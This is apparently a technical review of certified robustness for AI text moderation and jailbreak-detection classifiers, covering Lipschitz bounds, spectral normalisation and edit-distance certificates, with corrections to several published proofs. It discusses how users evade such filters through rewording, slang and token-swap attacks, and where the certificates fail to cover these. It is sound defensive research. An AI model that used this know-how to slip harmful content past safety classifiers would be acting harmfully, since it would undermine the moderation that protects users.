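# Certified robustness of text moderation classifiers to paraphrase and embedding changes

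## What a moderation classifier decides and what a certificate promises

A text moderation classifier is a program that reads a message and labels it harmful or acceptable. Social media platforms use these classifiers to screen posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to check what users type and what the language model answers. Achara and Chhabra (2025) point out in *Watching the AI Watchdogs* that these companies also use them to keep harmful text out of the data for fine-tuning their models. The label depends on a message's wording as well as its meaning, so a user whose message the classifier blocks can reword it and try again. Developers usually measure a classifier's resistance to this by trying rewordings themselves. A robustness certificate is instead a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters the label. The proof's value to a moderator depends on what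 the classifier computes and which changes fall within the limit.

### From text to label

The classifier first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its token embedding. An encoder, today usually a transformer (a neural network whose layers let tokens influence one another), condenses the sequence into a single vector for the whole text, called the pooled embedding. A small classifier called the head takes this vector as input. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write the head as σ(w·x + b), where x is the pooled embedding, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The number w·x + b is called the logit. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the message harmful when the score exceeds a threshold τ.

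Because the sigmoid is always increasing, comparing the score with τ is equivalent to comparing the logit with ln(τ/(1−τ)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about 0.85 for a threshold of 0.7. The distance between the logit and this value is the margin, and most certificates are calculated from it. The threshold is a policy choice. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes the usual practice in production, where the operator chooses a small tolerable false-positive rate (the share of acceptable messages wrongly flagged) and sets the threshold to meet it. Moving the threshold changes every margin and every certificate based on it, even though the network's weights stay the same.

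Two designs are common. One fine-tunes all of an encoder's weights along with the heads that classify its output. Na's classifier, LeanGuard, does this with an encoder of 395 million parameters and three linear heads, which predict whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the chatbot complied or refused. The other design trains only a small head on a frozen encoder. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sends each text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers, and trains a head of 0.85 million parameters on them. The Singapore government runs the resulting classifier. In a pilot, the frozen design reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) of 82.9 after a minute of training on an ordinary processor. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.1 after 16 hours on a graphics processor, though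 it did better on a benchmark of Singaporean English, by 89.8 to 85.8.

LionGuard 2 and LeanGuard are hard to certify for different reasons. LionGuard 2's head is small enough to analyse closely, but its encoder is available only through a company's API, and without the weights its operator cannot extend a proof from the pooled embedding back to the text. Anyone can download LeanGuard's weights, but a proof that starts from the text must cover a large transformer.

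Some moderation models have no separate head. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the content. The system normalises the logits of the tokens "yes" and "no" into a score and applies a threshold. This score equals the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so the definitions below still apply with that difference in place of the head's logit.

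### Which changes a certificate covers

A certificate always refers to a perturbation set, the collection of changed inputs for which the proof holds. Papers define these sets at different stages of the pipeline, and a guarantee for one set does not necessarily imply any guarantee for another.

Character edits are the changes closest to the raw text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures them by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. Both "id1ot" and "idi ot" are at distance one from "idiot". A certificate at distance two covers every string within two such edits, including strings nobody would write.

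In a word substitution attack, the attacker replaces words with similar ones. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gave each word a list of at most eight neighbours from a vector space built to keep antonyms apart, and used a language model to discard replacements that made the text implausible. Any number of words could change at once, so the median film review in the test data had 10³¹ variants. Other certificates limit how many words change without restricting what replaces them. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, defines its radius as the number of token positions at which two texts differ.

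The perturbation set can also be defined further along the pipeline, as a region of vectors. One option is to let the token embeddings shift by a small amount in any direction. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, and note that the region contains both meaningful texts and points that correspond to no sensible text. The other option is to shift the pooled embedding. This makes the proof much easier, since only the head remains to be analysed, but the guarantee then covers vectors, and it applies to actual messages only if someone also shows how far a rewording moves the pooled embedding.

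A limit on such shifts needs a distance. If two embeddings differ by δ₁, …, δ_d in their d coordinates, the l2 distance between them is the straight-line length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the l-infinity distance is the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δ_d|. The l2 distance is at least as large as the l-infinity distance and at most √d times as large. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this relation to convert certificates from one distance to the other. Converting an l2 certificate to l-infinity divides its radius by √d, so the guaranteed radius becomes much smaller when d is large. For example, moving each of LionGuard 2's 3,072 coordinates by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 and an l2 distance of about 0.55. A certificate for all l2 shifts up to 0.05 would therefore cover all l-infinity shifts only up to about 0.0009. Interpreting a radius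 requires knowing both which distance it uses and the scale of the encoder's embeddings.

Paraphrase is the change moderators care about most, but it has no agreed mathematical definition. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition is universally accepted. Some definitions require the same meaning, others approximately the same meaning, and others only that the sentences appear in similar contexts. A proof needs a rule that decides, for any two texts, whether one is a paraphrase of the other, and none of these definitions provides one.

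Building the set from small, safe-looking steps does not work either. When Jia and colleagues chained their word neighbours together, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single class that contained both "good" and "terrible". Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tabulated sixteen earlier studies of certification for text. They covered changes to characters or words, or regions around word embeddings, but none covered whole rewritten sentences. Only one used data on toxic comments, while most of the others used film reviews, news items and similar benchmarks.

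### Certificates, radii and accuracies

Let f be the classifier, x an input and B(x) its perturbation set. A certificate is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x). If a distance defines the set, the certified radius is the distance up to which the proof holds. The usual proof bounds how fast the classifier's score can change, which shows that the score cannot cross the decision threshold within that distance. The guarantee holds no matter how an attacker searches B(x), whereas a defence that has only withstood known attacks may fail against new ones.

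Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Heavy training on altered examples may make a model hard to fool without giving any way to prove that it is. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

La Malfa and colleagues define a text's maximal safe radius as the distance to the nearest point with a different label. Computing it exactly is NP-hard for neural networks and infeasible in practice for large ones. A certified radius gives a lower bound, and the distance to any successful attack gives an upper bound because the label is known to flip there.

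The same bracketing works for a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at the chosen radius. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a failure. Between them lies the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label on every member of the perturbation set. If a proof shows that the label stays correct throughout the set, then it does stay correct. If it stays correct throughout the set, no attack confined to the set can find a failure. Counting over the test inputs gives

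certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certificates from random sampling have a small stated probability of being wrong, so for them the left-hand inequality holds only with high confidence. Both inequalities also assume the same classifier, test inputs and perturbation set.

Jia and colleagues measured both of these bounds for word substitutions. They tested models on judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising variants of a text.

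| Task and network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | with randomly substituted examples | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, convolutional | to make the proof succeed | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention-based | with randomly substituted examples | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| SNLI, attention-based | to make the proof succeed | 72.4% | 73.7% |

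For models trained to make the proof succeed, the two numbers narrow the true robust accuracy to a range of about one percentage point. In the fourth row, it could be almost anywhere between 1% and 71%.

### Why certified and measured results differ

A wide bracket can come from a loose bound. To keep the calculation feasible, certification methods overestimate how far the output can move, and the overestimate tends to grow with each layer. Brau and colleagues give the example of multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers (the most that each layer's output can change per unit of change in its input), which typically greatly overestimates the constant for the whole network. The classifier may therefore be robust on many inputs that the method cannot certify.

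The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can also come from an incomplete attack. The genetic algorithm kept 60 candidates and ran for 40 rounds, while the median review had 10³¹ possible variants. It still took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, whereas computing the certificates took five seconds. *CERT-ED* (2024) stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted a timeout as a failed attack, which is a reasonable way to limit computation but can only raise the measured accuracy under attack. One cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak, and Jia and colleagues leave both explanations open for their models trained on examples with substituted words.

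A mismatch between the certified set and what users write is harder to repair, because neither a tighter bound nor a longer search helps. In *Text-CRS* (2023), two earlier methods that certify only word substitutions had 0% certified accuracy against attacks that reorder, insert or delete words. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, collected misspellings that people had used to disguise toxic words, arguing that algorithms do not reproduce all the traits of human-written ones. Misspelling may not be the main way people disguise toxic text. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance video games, found some form of disguise in nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo. Community slang and memes appeared in 26.49% of toxic passages, while words swapped for ones that sound or look alike, the closest to character edits, appeared in 5.03%. These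 proportions come from one fan community and may well differ elsewhere, but a certificate for small spelling changes would not have covered most of these disguises.

The certified set can also include changes no attacker could make, such as embeddings that match no text. Including them lowers certified accuracy without protecting against any real attack. When the certified set and the attacked set differ, the inequalities above no longer apply, so a classifier can have high certified accuracy for word substitutions and much lower accuracy under paraphrase.

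### Evasion in one direction

Someone trying to get abuse past a filter wants a harmful message to pass as acceptable, and gains nothing from having an acceptable message flagged. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, build this asymmetry into the definition of a certificate, with spam filtering and hate speech removal among their examples. They name one class as sensitive and certify only inputs that the classifier places in it. For moderation, a one-sided certificate guarantees that a message flagged as harmful stays flagged under every change in the set. Proving this requires only a lower bound on the logit. Kezins and colleagues run a check of this kind when they test whether a whole region of harmful embeddings lies above the threshold.

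One-sided results should be reported with accuracy on the other class, because a classifier that flags everything has an infinite certified radius on every harmful message and is useless. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy on the sensitive class and ordinary accuracy on the other class as a trade-off that the threshold controls. They compare methods at the threshold where the two classes have equal accuracy on unaltered inputs. A moderation team would more likely set the threshold by the false-positive rate it can tolerate, then measure certified accuracy on harmful messages at that threshold. If the team also worries that small changes could cause acceptable posts to be flagged, it needs certificates for acceptable posts too.

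A certified label can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. If the classifier misses a threat, a two-sided certificate on that message guarantees that it will also miss every version within that neighbourhood. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting a certified input only if the classifier labels it correctly, but measuring it requires a test set with known labels, which live messages don't have.

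The assumption that a message's label should stay the same can fail under paraphrase. Achara and Chhabra had a language model paraphrase harmful comments, then checked a sample by hand. In 19 of 200 from one collection and 16 of 100 from another, the paraphrase was no longer harmful. The label should have changed for those messages, so a certificate covering them would have guaranteed the wrong label.

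## Proofs for the head: Lipschitz constants and spectral normalisation

A proof for the head starts from the pooled embedding. Dividing the message's margin by the head's Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius around that embedding.

### From a margin to a radius

Let g(z) be the logit for a pooled embedding z, and write ‖·‖ for l2 length. The head has Lipschitz constant L if

|g(z′) − g(z)| ≤ L · ‖z′ − z‖ for all z and z′.

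Any L that satisfies this is valid for a proof, but the smallest one gives the largest radius. With a threshold of 0.5, the label changes when the logit reaches 0. If a message has a positive logit and its embedding moves by a distance r, the logit falls by at most L·r, so it stays above 0 as long as r is less than g(z)/L. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers negative logits, so the certified radius is |g(z)|/L in both cases. For another threshold τ, the numerator becomes |g(z) − ln(τ/(1−τ))|.

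Some heads return one logit per category, such as harassment, self-harm and "none of these", and the classifier picks the largest. The label then changes when another logit overtakes the top one. Let F(z) be the list of logits, L its Lipschitz constant and y the winning category. The difference F_y − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance, and the certified radius is

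(F_y(z) − the largest other logit) / (√2 · L).

In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) credit this bound to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama. Brau and colleagues also state it for other distances. For example, √2 becomes 2 if changes in both the embedding and the logits are measured with the l-infinity distance. Once L is known, each certificate takes one run of the network, because the margin comes from logits the classifier already computes.

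With only two categories, this formula can certify a much smaller radius than could be proved. Suppose the head is linear, with weights c + w/2 for "harmful" and c − w/2 for "acceptable". The shared part c shifts both logits equally, so it never affects the label, but it does increase L. If w has length 4 and c is perpendicular to it with length 10, then √2·L is 20, and a margin of 1.2 gives a radius of 0.06. Subtracting one logit from the other first leaves a single logit with Lipschitz constant 4, which gives a radius of 0.30.

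Using the logit also gives a larger certified radius than using the score between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, correcting an earlier paper that put it at 1. A logit of 1.2 corresponds to a score of 0.77, which is 0.27 above the threshold. If the logit's constant is 4, the score's constant is at most 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the radius is 0.27 from the score and 0.30 from the logit. The difference grows with confidence because the sigmoid flattens out. At a logit of 6, the radius is 0.50 from the score and 1.5 from the logit.

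### The exact radius of a linear head

A linear head computes g(z) = w·z + b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·(z′ − z) is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between z and z′, so L = ‖w‖ and the certified radius is

|w·z + b| / ‖w‖.

The bound is exact here, because moving z by this distance straight towards the boundary, along w or −w, brings the logit to 0, and any further step changes the label. Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifier" for a classifier whose score equals the distance to its own boundary. A linear head with ‖w‖ = 1 is the simplest example.

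Consider an encoder that scales every pooled embedding to length 1, and a head with ‖w‖ = 4. A message with logit 1.2 has a certified radius of 1.2/4 = 0.30. For unit-length vectors, distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) are two ways of giving the same information, since

‖z − z′‖² = 2 − 2·cos(z, z′).

A distance of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.09/2 = 0.955, and the certificate covers every text whose embedding has a higher similarity than this to the original. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.85 lies √0.30 ≈ 0.55 away, well outside the radius. The classifier may still flag it, since most directions do not lead to the boundary, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. For the certificate to cover this paraphrase, the original message would need a logit of about 2.2, or a score of 0.90.

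For a linear head, the certificate is a rescaled logit, so it ranks messages exactly as the score does, and a team can calculate certified accuracy from scores it already has. In this example, the certified accuracy at radius 0.30 is the share of test messages that are harmful and score above 0.77, plus the share that are acceptable and score below 0.23. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the radius of the message with logit 1.2 from 0.30 to 0.09.

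The radius is slightly pessimistic for unit-length embeddings. A straight step towards the boundary usually leaves the sphere on which all real embeddings lie, so the nearest embedding with the other label may be further away than 0.30. The calculation on the sphere is still simple. Let a be the cosine between z and w, and let c be the cosine with w at which the logit reaches 0. Then no unit vector whose cosine with z exceeds

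a·c + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − c²)

can have the other label. If b = −2 and a = 0.8, the logit is again 1.2 and c is 0.5, which puts the cut-off at 0.92 instead of 0.955. The gain depends on how closely the embedding lines up with w. When a is 0.15 and c is −0.15 there is none at all.

All of these distances are between embeddings. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) explains that a radius ε around an embedding gives a radius ε/L around the input if the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, but gives no guarantee about the input if the encoder has no Lipschitz constant, as with encoders built on standard attention.

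### Why rescaling a trained head changes nothing

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm so that the layer cannot lengthen any vector. For a linear head with one logit, the matrix is a single row w and its spectral norm is ‖w‖.

Applying spectral normalisation to a finished head does not enlarge its certificates if the weights and bias are scaled together. In the example, dividing both w and b by 4 reduces the logit from 1.2 to 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant from 4 to 1, so the radius is still 0.3/1 = 0.30. Multiplying both by 10 instead gives a logit of 12 and a score above 0.9999, but the radius is again 0.30. Rescaling does not move the decision boundary, so the distance to it cannot change. The radius depends only on the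 ratio of the logit to the Lipschitz constant, so neither a near-certain score nor a small Lipschitz constant is evidence of a large radius.

Rescaling the weights can change the classifier's decisions unless the bias and threshold are adjusted to match. The usual formula for a spectrally normalised layer, which Delattre and Cao give, divides the weights but leaves the bias b unchanged. For the trained head, where b = −2, this reduces w·z from 3.2 to 0.8 and the logit from 1.2 to −1.2, so the classifier stops flagging the message. Dividing b by the same factor gives a logit of 0.3, but a threshold of τ = 0.7 corresponds to a logit of 0.85, so the classifier still misses a message it flagged before rescaling.

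The constraint can help only if it acts during training. Training can lower an unconstrained head's loss by making w longer, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 without moving the boundary. With ‖w‖ fixed at 1, the loss can fall only if the boundary shifts or turns. Whether the boundary ends up further from the messages depends on the loss function. On unit-length embeddings with ‖w‖ = 1 and b = 0, every score lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The gradient of cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is then less than three times as large for the worst-classified message as for the best-classified one, so much of the training signal comes from messages that already have a comfortable margin.

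Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a constrained Lipschitz constant can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero if its training ignores margins. They describe two remedies. One is a hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − margin), which penalises every example whose margin is too small to certify radius ε. The other is a version of cross-entropy that subtracts a fixed amount from the correct category's logit, which pushes training towards larger margins, and divides all the logits by a temperature so that a constrained network can still assign high probabilities.

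A head with a single linear logit doesn't need these methods. The √2 applies only when there are several logits, and without it, training with the hinge loss and ‖w‖ ≤ 1 gives the soft-margin support vector machine, a method from the 1990s. Limiting ‖w‖ under cross-entropy is ordinary L2-regularised logistic regression. A team with a linear head on a frozen encoder can therefore get the same effect by tuning the regularisation strength and checking the radii on held-out messages. Spectral normalisation is more useful when the head has several layers.

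### Heads with several layers

LionGuard 2's head has 0.85 million parameters, while a single linear logit on its embeddings would need only 3,073. The head must therefore have hidden layers, and no simple formula gives the distance to its decision boundary. The usual approach is to bound how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. If the first layer stretches any change by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁·L₂. Luo and colleagues give the short proof. A linear layer stretches a change by at most its spectral norm, and the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, by at most 1. The product of the linear layers' spectral norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the head.

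It can be much larger than the true one. Take a head with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one logit, with weights

W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = (0.4, 2).

The spectral norms are 3 and √(0.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.04, and their product is 6.12. When both hidden units are active, the head computes W₂W₁z = 1.2·z₁ + 1.0·z₂, whose Lipschitz constant is √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.56. Switching off either unit only lowers this, so 1.56 is the true constant. The product bound is almost four times too large because W₁ magnifies the first coordinate, while W₂ gives most weight to the second, which W₁ halves. With a margin of 1.2, the product certifies a radius of 0.20 and the true constant certifies 0.77.

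There were only four on-off patterns of the hidden units to check here, but 256 units would have 2²⁵⁶, and Delattre and Cao cite a 2018 proof that computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general. They also show how quickly the product bound loosens with depth. A linear network of 110 layers had a true constant of about 235 but a product bound of about 10¹⁰, even though that product corresponds to an average spectral norm of only 1.23 per layer. The bound has far less room to loosen in a head with two or three layers, which is one reason proofs for the head are more useful than proofs for a whole deep network.

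Spectral normalisation sets the product of the layers' spectral norms to 1, but it does not make that product an accurate estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Normalising the two layers in the example gives diag(1, 0.17) and (0.20, 0.98). The bound is now 1 and the true constant is 0.26, so the bound is still almost four times too large. The certified radius is still 0.20, because the logit has shrunk by the same factor as the bound. The same rescaling argument holds for ReLU heads of any depth, provided that the biases are scaled down to match.

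The slack remains because the spectral norm restricts only the direction that a layer stretches most. The layer can still shrink other directions that the next layer depends on. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues describe three ways of obtaining them during training. The first penalises the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which brings W close to orthogonal but gives no guarantee. The second trains an unconstrained matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal one with a formula, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The third modifies the optimiser so that every step produces an orthogonal matrix. They decline to rank the methods, since the best choice depends on memory, computing time and the radius one wants to certify.

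A layer with a skip connection adds its input to its output, so its Lipschitz constant can be 1 + s even if the weights inside have spectral norm at most s. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the constant of a network with n such layers as (1 + s)ⁿ. A head with two of them and s = 1 would have a bound of 4, so a radius calculated with L = 1 because the head is "spectrally normalised" would be four times too large.

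### Computing the spectral norm

During training the weights change at every step, and calculating the spectral norm exactly each time would be slow. Spectral normalisation uses an approximation called power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector u of length 1.
2. Set v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖.
3. Set u = Wv / ‖Wv‖.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as wanted, then return the estimate uᵀWv.

Each round multiplies the part of u along the most-stretched direction by the square of the spectral norm and every other part by a smaller factor, so after enough rounds that direction dominates. For an m×n matrix, T rounds take on the order of T·m·n operations, as Jiang and colleagues note. Software keeps u and v from one training step to the next. Since the weights change little in a step, one round per step is usually enough to keep the estimate close.

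The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because uᵀWv cannot exceed the spectral norm when u and v have length 1. An underestimate is harmless if the aim is to stabilise training, but in a proof it makes the certified radius too large. Suppose W = diag(3, 0.5) and the starting vector points almost entirely along the second coordinate, with a component of 0.01 along the first. The first three rounds give estimates of 0.53, 2.73 and 2.9998. Someone who stopped after one round and divided W by 0.53 would believe that the layer's spectral norm was 1, when it would actually be 5.7.

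A sound certificate therefore needs an upper bound, computed once after training on the weights the classifier will actually use. For matrices the size of a moderation head, a standard singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm to within rounding error, and a small safety allowance covers the rounding. There are also formulas that err on the safe side by construction. For any whole number k ≥ 1,

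‖W‖ ≤ ( ‖(WᵀW)ᵏ‖_F )^(1/(2k)),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The right-hand side approaches the spectral norm from above as k grows. For diag(3, 0.5) it is already 3.0006 at k = 1.

AOL, one of the training methods Brau and colleagues list, avoids estimating the spectral norm. It divides each column i of W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW, which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. Applied to diag(3, 0.5), AOL gives the identity matrix, whereas spectral normalisation gives approximately diag(1, 0.17). Because AOL rescales each column differently, it changes what the layer computes and must be applied during training.

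### Measurements on images and on comments

The experiment closest to a certified moderation head classifies images rather than text. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) trained small heads to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, using frozen features from an image encoder, 2,048 numbers per image. One head was an ordinary network with 32 hidden units. The other began with a circulant layer, in which each row of the weight matrix repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. A Fourier transform turns such a matrix into a diagonal one, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value on that diagonal and can be computed without power iteration.

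Both heads classified 97.1% of test pictures correctly. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 200 for the circulant head and about 5,200 for the ordinary one. This 26-fold difference would prove little on its own, since shrinking the last layer of any head also lowers the bound. But the circulant head's certified radii were also larger, so its margins had not shrunk in proportion to the bound. The paper plots the radii but gives no summary statistic, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The radii are conservative because Margaryan and Hamelryck divide the margin by 2L, when dividing by √2·L would be enough.

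Neither head used spectral normalisation, so the result concerns the benefit of a particular layer structure. Training was Bayesian and produced a probability distribution over weights. Each radius holds for one set of weights drawn from that distribution, not for a prediction averaged over many draws. The circulant head's probabilities were somewhat worse, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.136 against 0.098 (lower is better). Margaryan and Hamelryck present the radii as a diagnostic of the head's geometry, not as a guarantee of robustness. Whether a moderation head on frozen text embeddings would benefit in the same way is an open question.

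No published test appears to report certified radii for a spectrally normalised head on moderation data. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) did use the technique for moderation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, where a spectrally normalised version of the encoder BERT was one of five models trained on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested on comments from news sites. They found that sending human moderators the comments a classifier was least sure about worked better than sending those it scored as most toxic. They measured the accuracy of the classifier and moderators together, not how far an embedding can move before the label changes.

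A related constraint has been tried on toxic comments with certificates in view. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, built a small classifier that reads token embeddings one at a time and updates a list of eight numbers, its state, by the rule

new state = A · old state + B · token embedding.

The logit is a linear function of the final state and the last token embedding. The perturbation set lets every coordinate of every token embedding shift by up to δ. A shift early in the message is multiplied by the matrix A again at each later token, so its effect can grow or fade. Thapliyal measures A by its largest row sum of absolute values, the counterpart of the spectral norm for l-infinity distances, and adds a penalty to the training loss whenever this sum exceeds 1. The sum was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without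 it. Over the classifier's maximum of 64 tokens, the bound on the accumulated shift is about 62 times the effect of a single token's shift with the penalty and about 2,900 times without it.

The classifier was trained on 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection, and a further 600 were used for certification. The percentages below are shares of the correctly classified comments, so certified accuracy in the usual sense would be lower.

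| Shift allowed per coordinate (δ) | Toxic comments, with penalty | Toxic comments, without | All comments, with penalty | All comments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 58.8% | 24.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 23.5% | 6.1% | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 11.8% | 0% | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 5.9% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |

The penalty raises the certified share at every radius, but above the smallest radius it adds fewer percentage points for toxic comments, the ones someone would try to disguise, than for comments overall. The radii are also tiny compared with the distances Thapliyal measured between the embeddings of related words. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average shift from dropping one letter of a word. A radius of 0.001 only reaches the lower end of the distances between synonyms, and about one toxic comment in eight is certified at that radius. These measurements are hard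 to reconcile with Thapliyal's description of the perturbation set as capturing paraphrase. Small margins are the main obstacle. The average logit of a correctly flagged toxic comment was 0.14, while at δ = 0.001 the logit could move by 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments.

A row sum below 1 is sufficient for certifying long messages and convenient to enforce, but it is not necessary, contrary to another of Thapliyal's claims. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has a row sum of 2, yet its square is zero, so any shift disappears after two tokens.

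The same paper trained a larger head with a similar penalty to detect jailbreak prompts, which try to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The exact proof does not extend to this head, and an attack that swapped tokens using the head's gradients succeeded every time on plainly worded harmful requests. Logistic regression on the average of the same token embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well, and it can be certified with the formula for linear heads. If every coordinate of every token embedding moves by at most δ, so does every coordinate of their average, and the logit changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Dividing the logit's absolute value by that sum gives the exact radius for the perturbation set that Thapliyal uses, and this radius does not shrink as messages get longer. This contradicts Thapliyal's reason for favouring the larger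 head, which is that no such linear classifier can be certified at any radius.

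## Text classifiers trained under a Lipschitz constraint: what was certified

Certificates for a classifier head cover only changes to the pooled embedding. Certifying changes to the text itself requires a bound on every layer, including the one that turns characters into vectors, and a distance that counts edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built a small classifier of this kind, LipsLev. They also tried every possible single edit on their test messages, which shows how much of the classifier's actual robustness the certificates capture.

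### How LipsLev counts edits

LipsLev represents a text as a sequence of lower-case characters and maps each one to a vector of 150 numbers. A convolutional layer with 100 filters then slides along the sequence, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a window of five or ten neighbouring characters. The network applies ReLU, sums the results over all positions and passes the total to a linear layer with one logit per category.

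The Levenshtein distance compares strings, but after the first layer the network handles sequences of vectors. LipsLev compares these with the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng introduced in 2004. An alignment pairs the vectors of two sequences in order, with a zero vector filling each gap, and its total is the sum of the distances between paired vectors. The ERP distance is the smallest total over all alignments. For the sequences (3, 1, 5) and (3, 5), the best alignment puts the gap opposite the 1, so the distance is 1. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the l-infinity distance is used to compare vectors, each edit adds 1 to the total and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

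Each layer then gets a constant that limits how much it can increase this distance:

- For the embedding layer, M(E) is the length of the longest character vector or the greatest distance between two character vectors, whichever is larger. An insertion or deletion costs at most the first, and a replacement at most the second.
- For the convolution, M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where K_i contains the filter weights for position i of a window of width q. A replaced character falls within q windows, once at each position.
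- ReLU and the sum over positions have a constant of 1.
- For the last layer, the constant is ‖w_y − w_j‖, where w_y and w_j are the weights of the winning category y and a rival category j.

Multiplying these gives G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ · M(K) · M(E), the most that one edit should be able to change the difference between the two logits. As with the head, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, but here it is rounded down to a whole number of edits. If G is 1 and the margin is 2.4, the radius is two edits.

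During training, LipsLev divides the output of every layer by that layer's constant, so G never exceeds 1. Doing this to a finished network would not change the radii, for the same reason that rescaling a trained head doesn't. Under the constraint, training can increase confidence only by finding weights that separate the categories better for the same G. Training needed an unusually high learning rate of 100. Afterward, the divisions can be folded into the weights, so they add no computation at run time. The final certificate also replaces M(E) with a smaller number based on the characters in the message.

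### Insertions and deletions break the proof

The bound on the convolution is correct for replacements but not for insertions and deletions. Take an alphabet of two letters, with a represented by +½ and b by −½, so that M(E) = 1. Let the network have one filter of width ten with the weights

(−1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1),

so that M(K) = 10. On the text "abababababababababab", every full window gives 0, because the two halves of the filter cancel. Now insert one b in the middle, giving "ababababab" followed by "bababababab". Of the windows that cross the doubled b, five give positive values (1, 3, 5, 3 and 1) and ReLU sets the others to 0. Windows at the ends of the text are unaffected. The total therefore rises by 13 after a single edit, although the theorem allows at most 10.

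The error in the published proof is that the best alignment of the two texts is chosen separately for each of the ten filter positions, whereas a valid comparison has to use one alignment for all ten. An insertion shifts the rest of the text by one place, so a window that crosses it can differ from its counterpart at many positions. In a long text, where other filters contribute weak evidence for the current label, a message can be certified against one edit and still change label after such an insertion. Luo and colleagues repeat the guarantee in their review without noting the problem.

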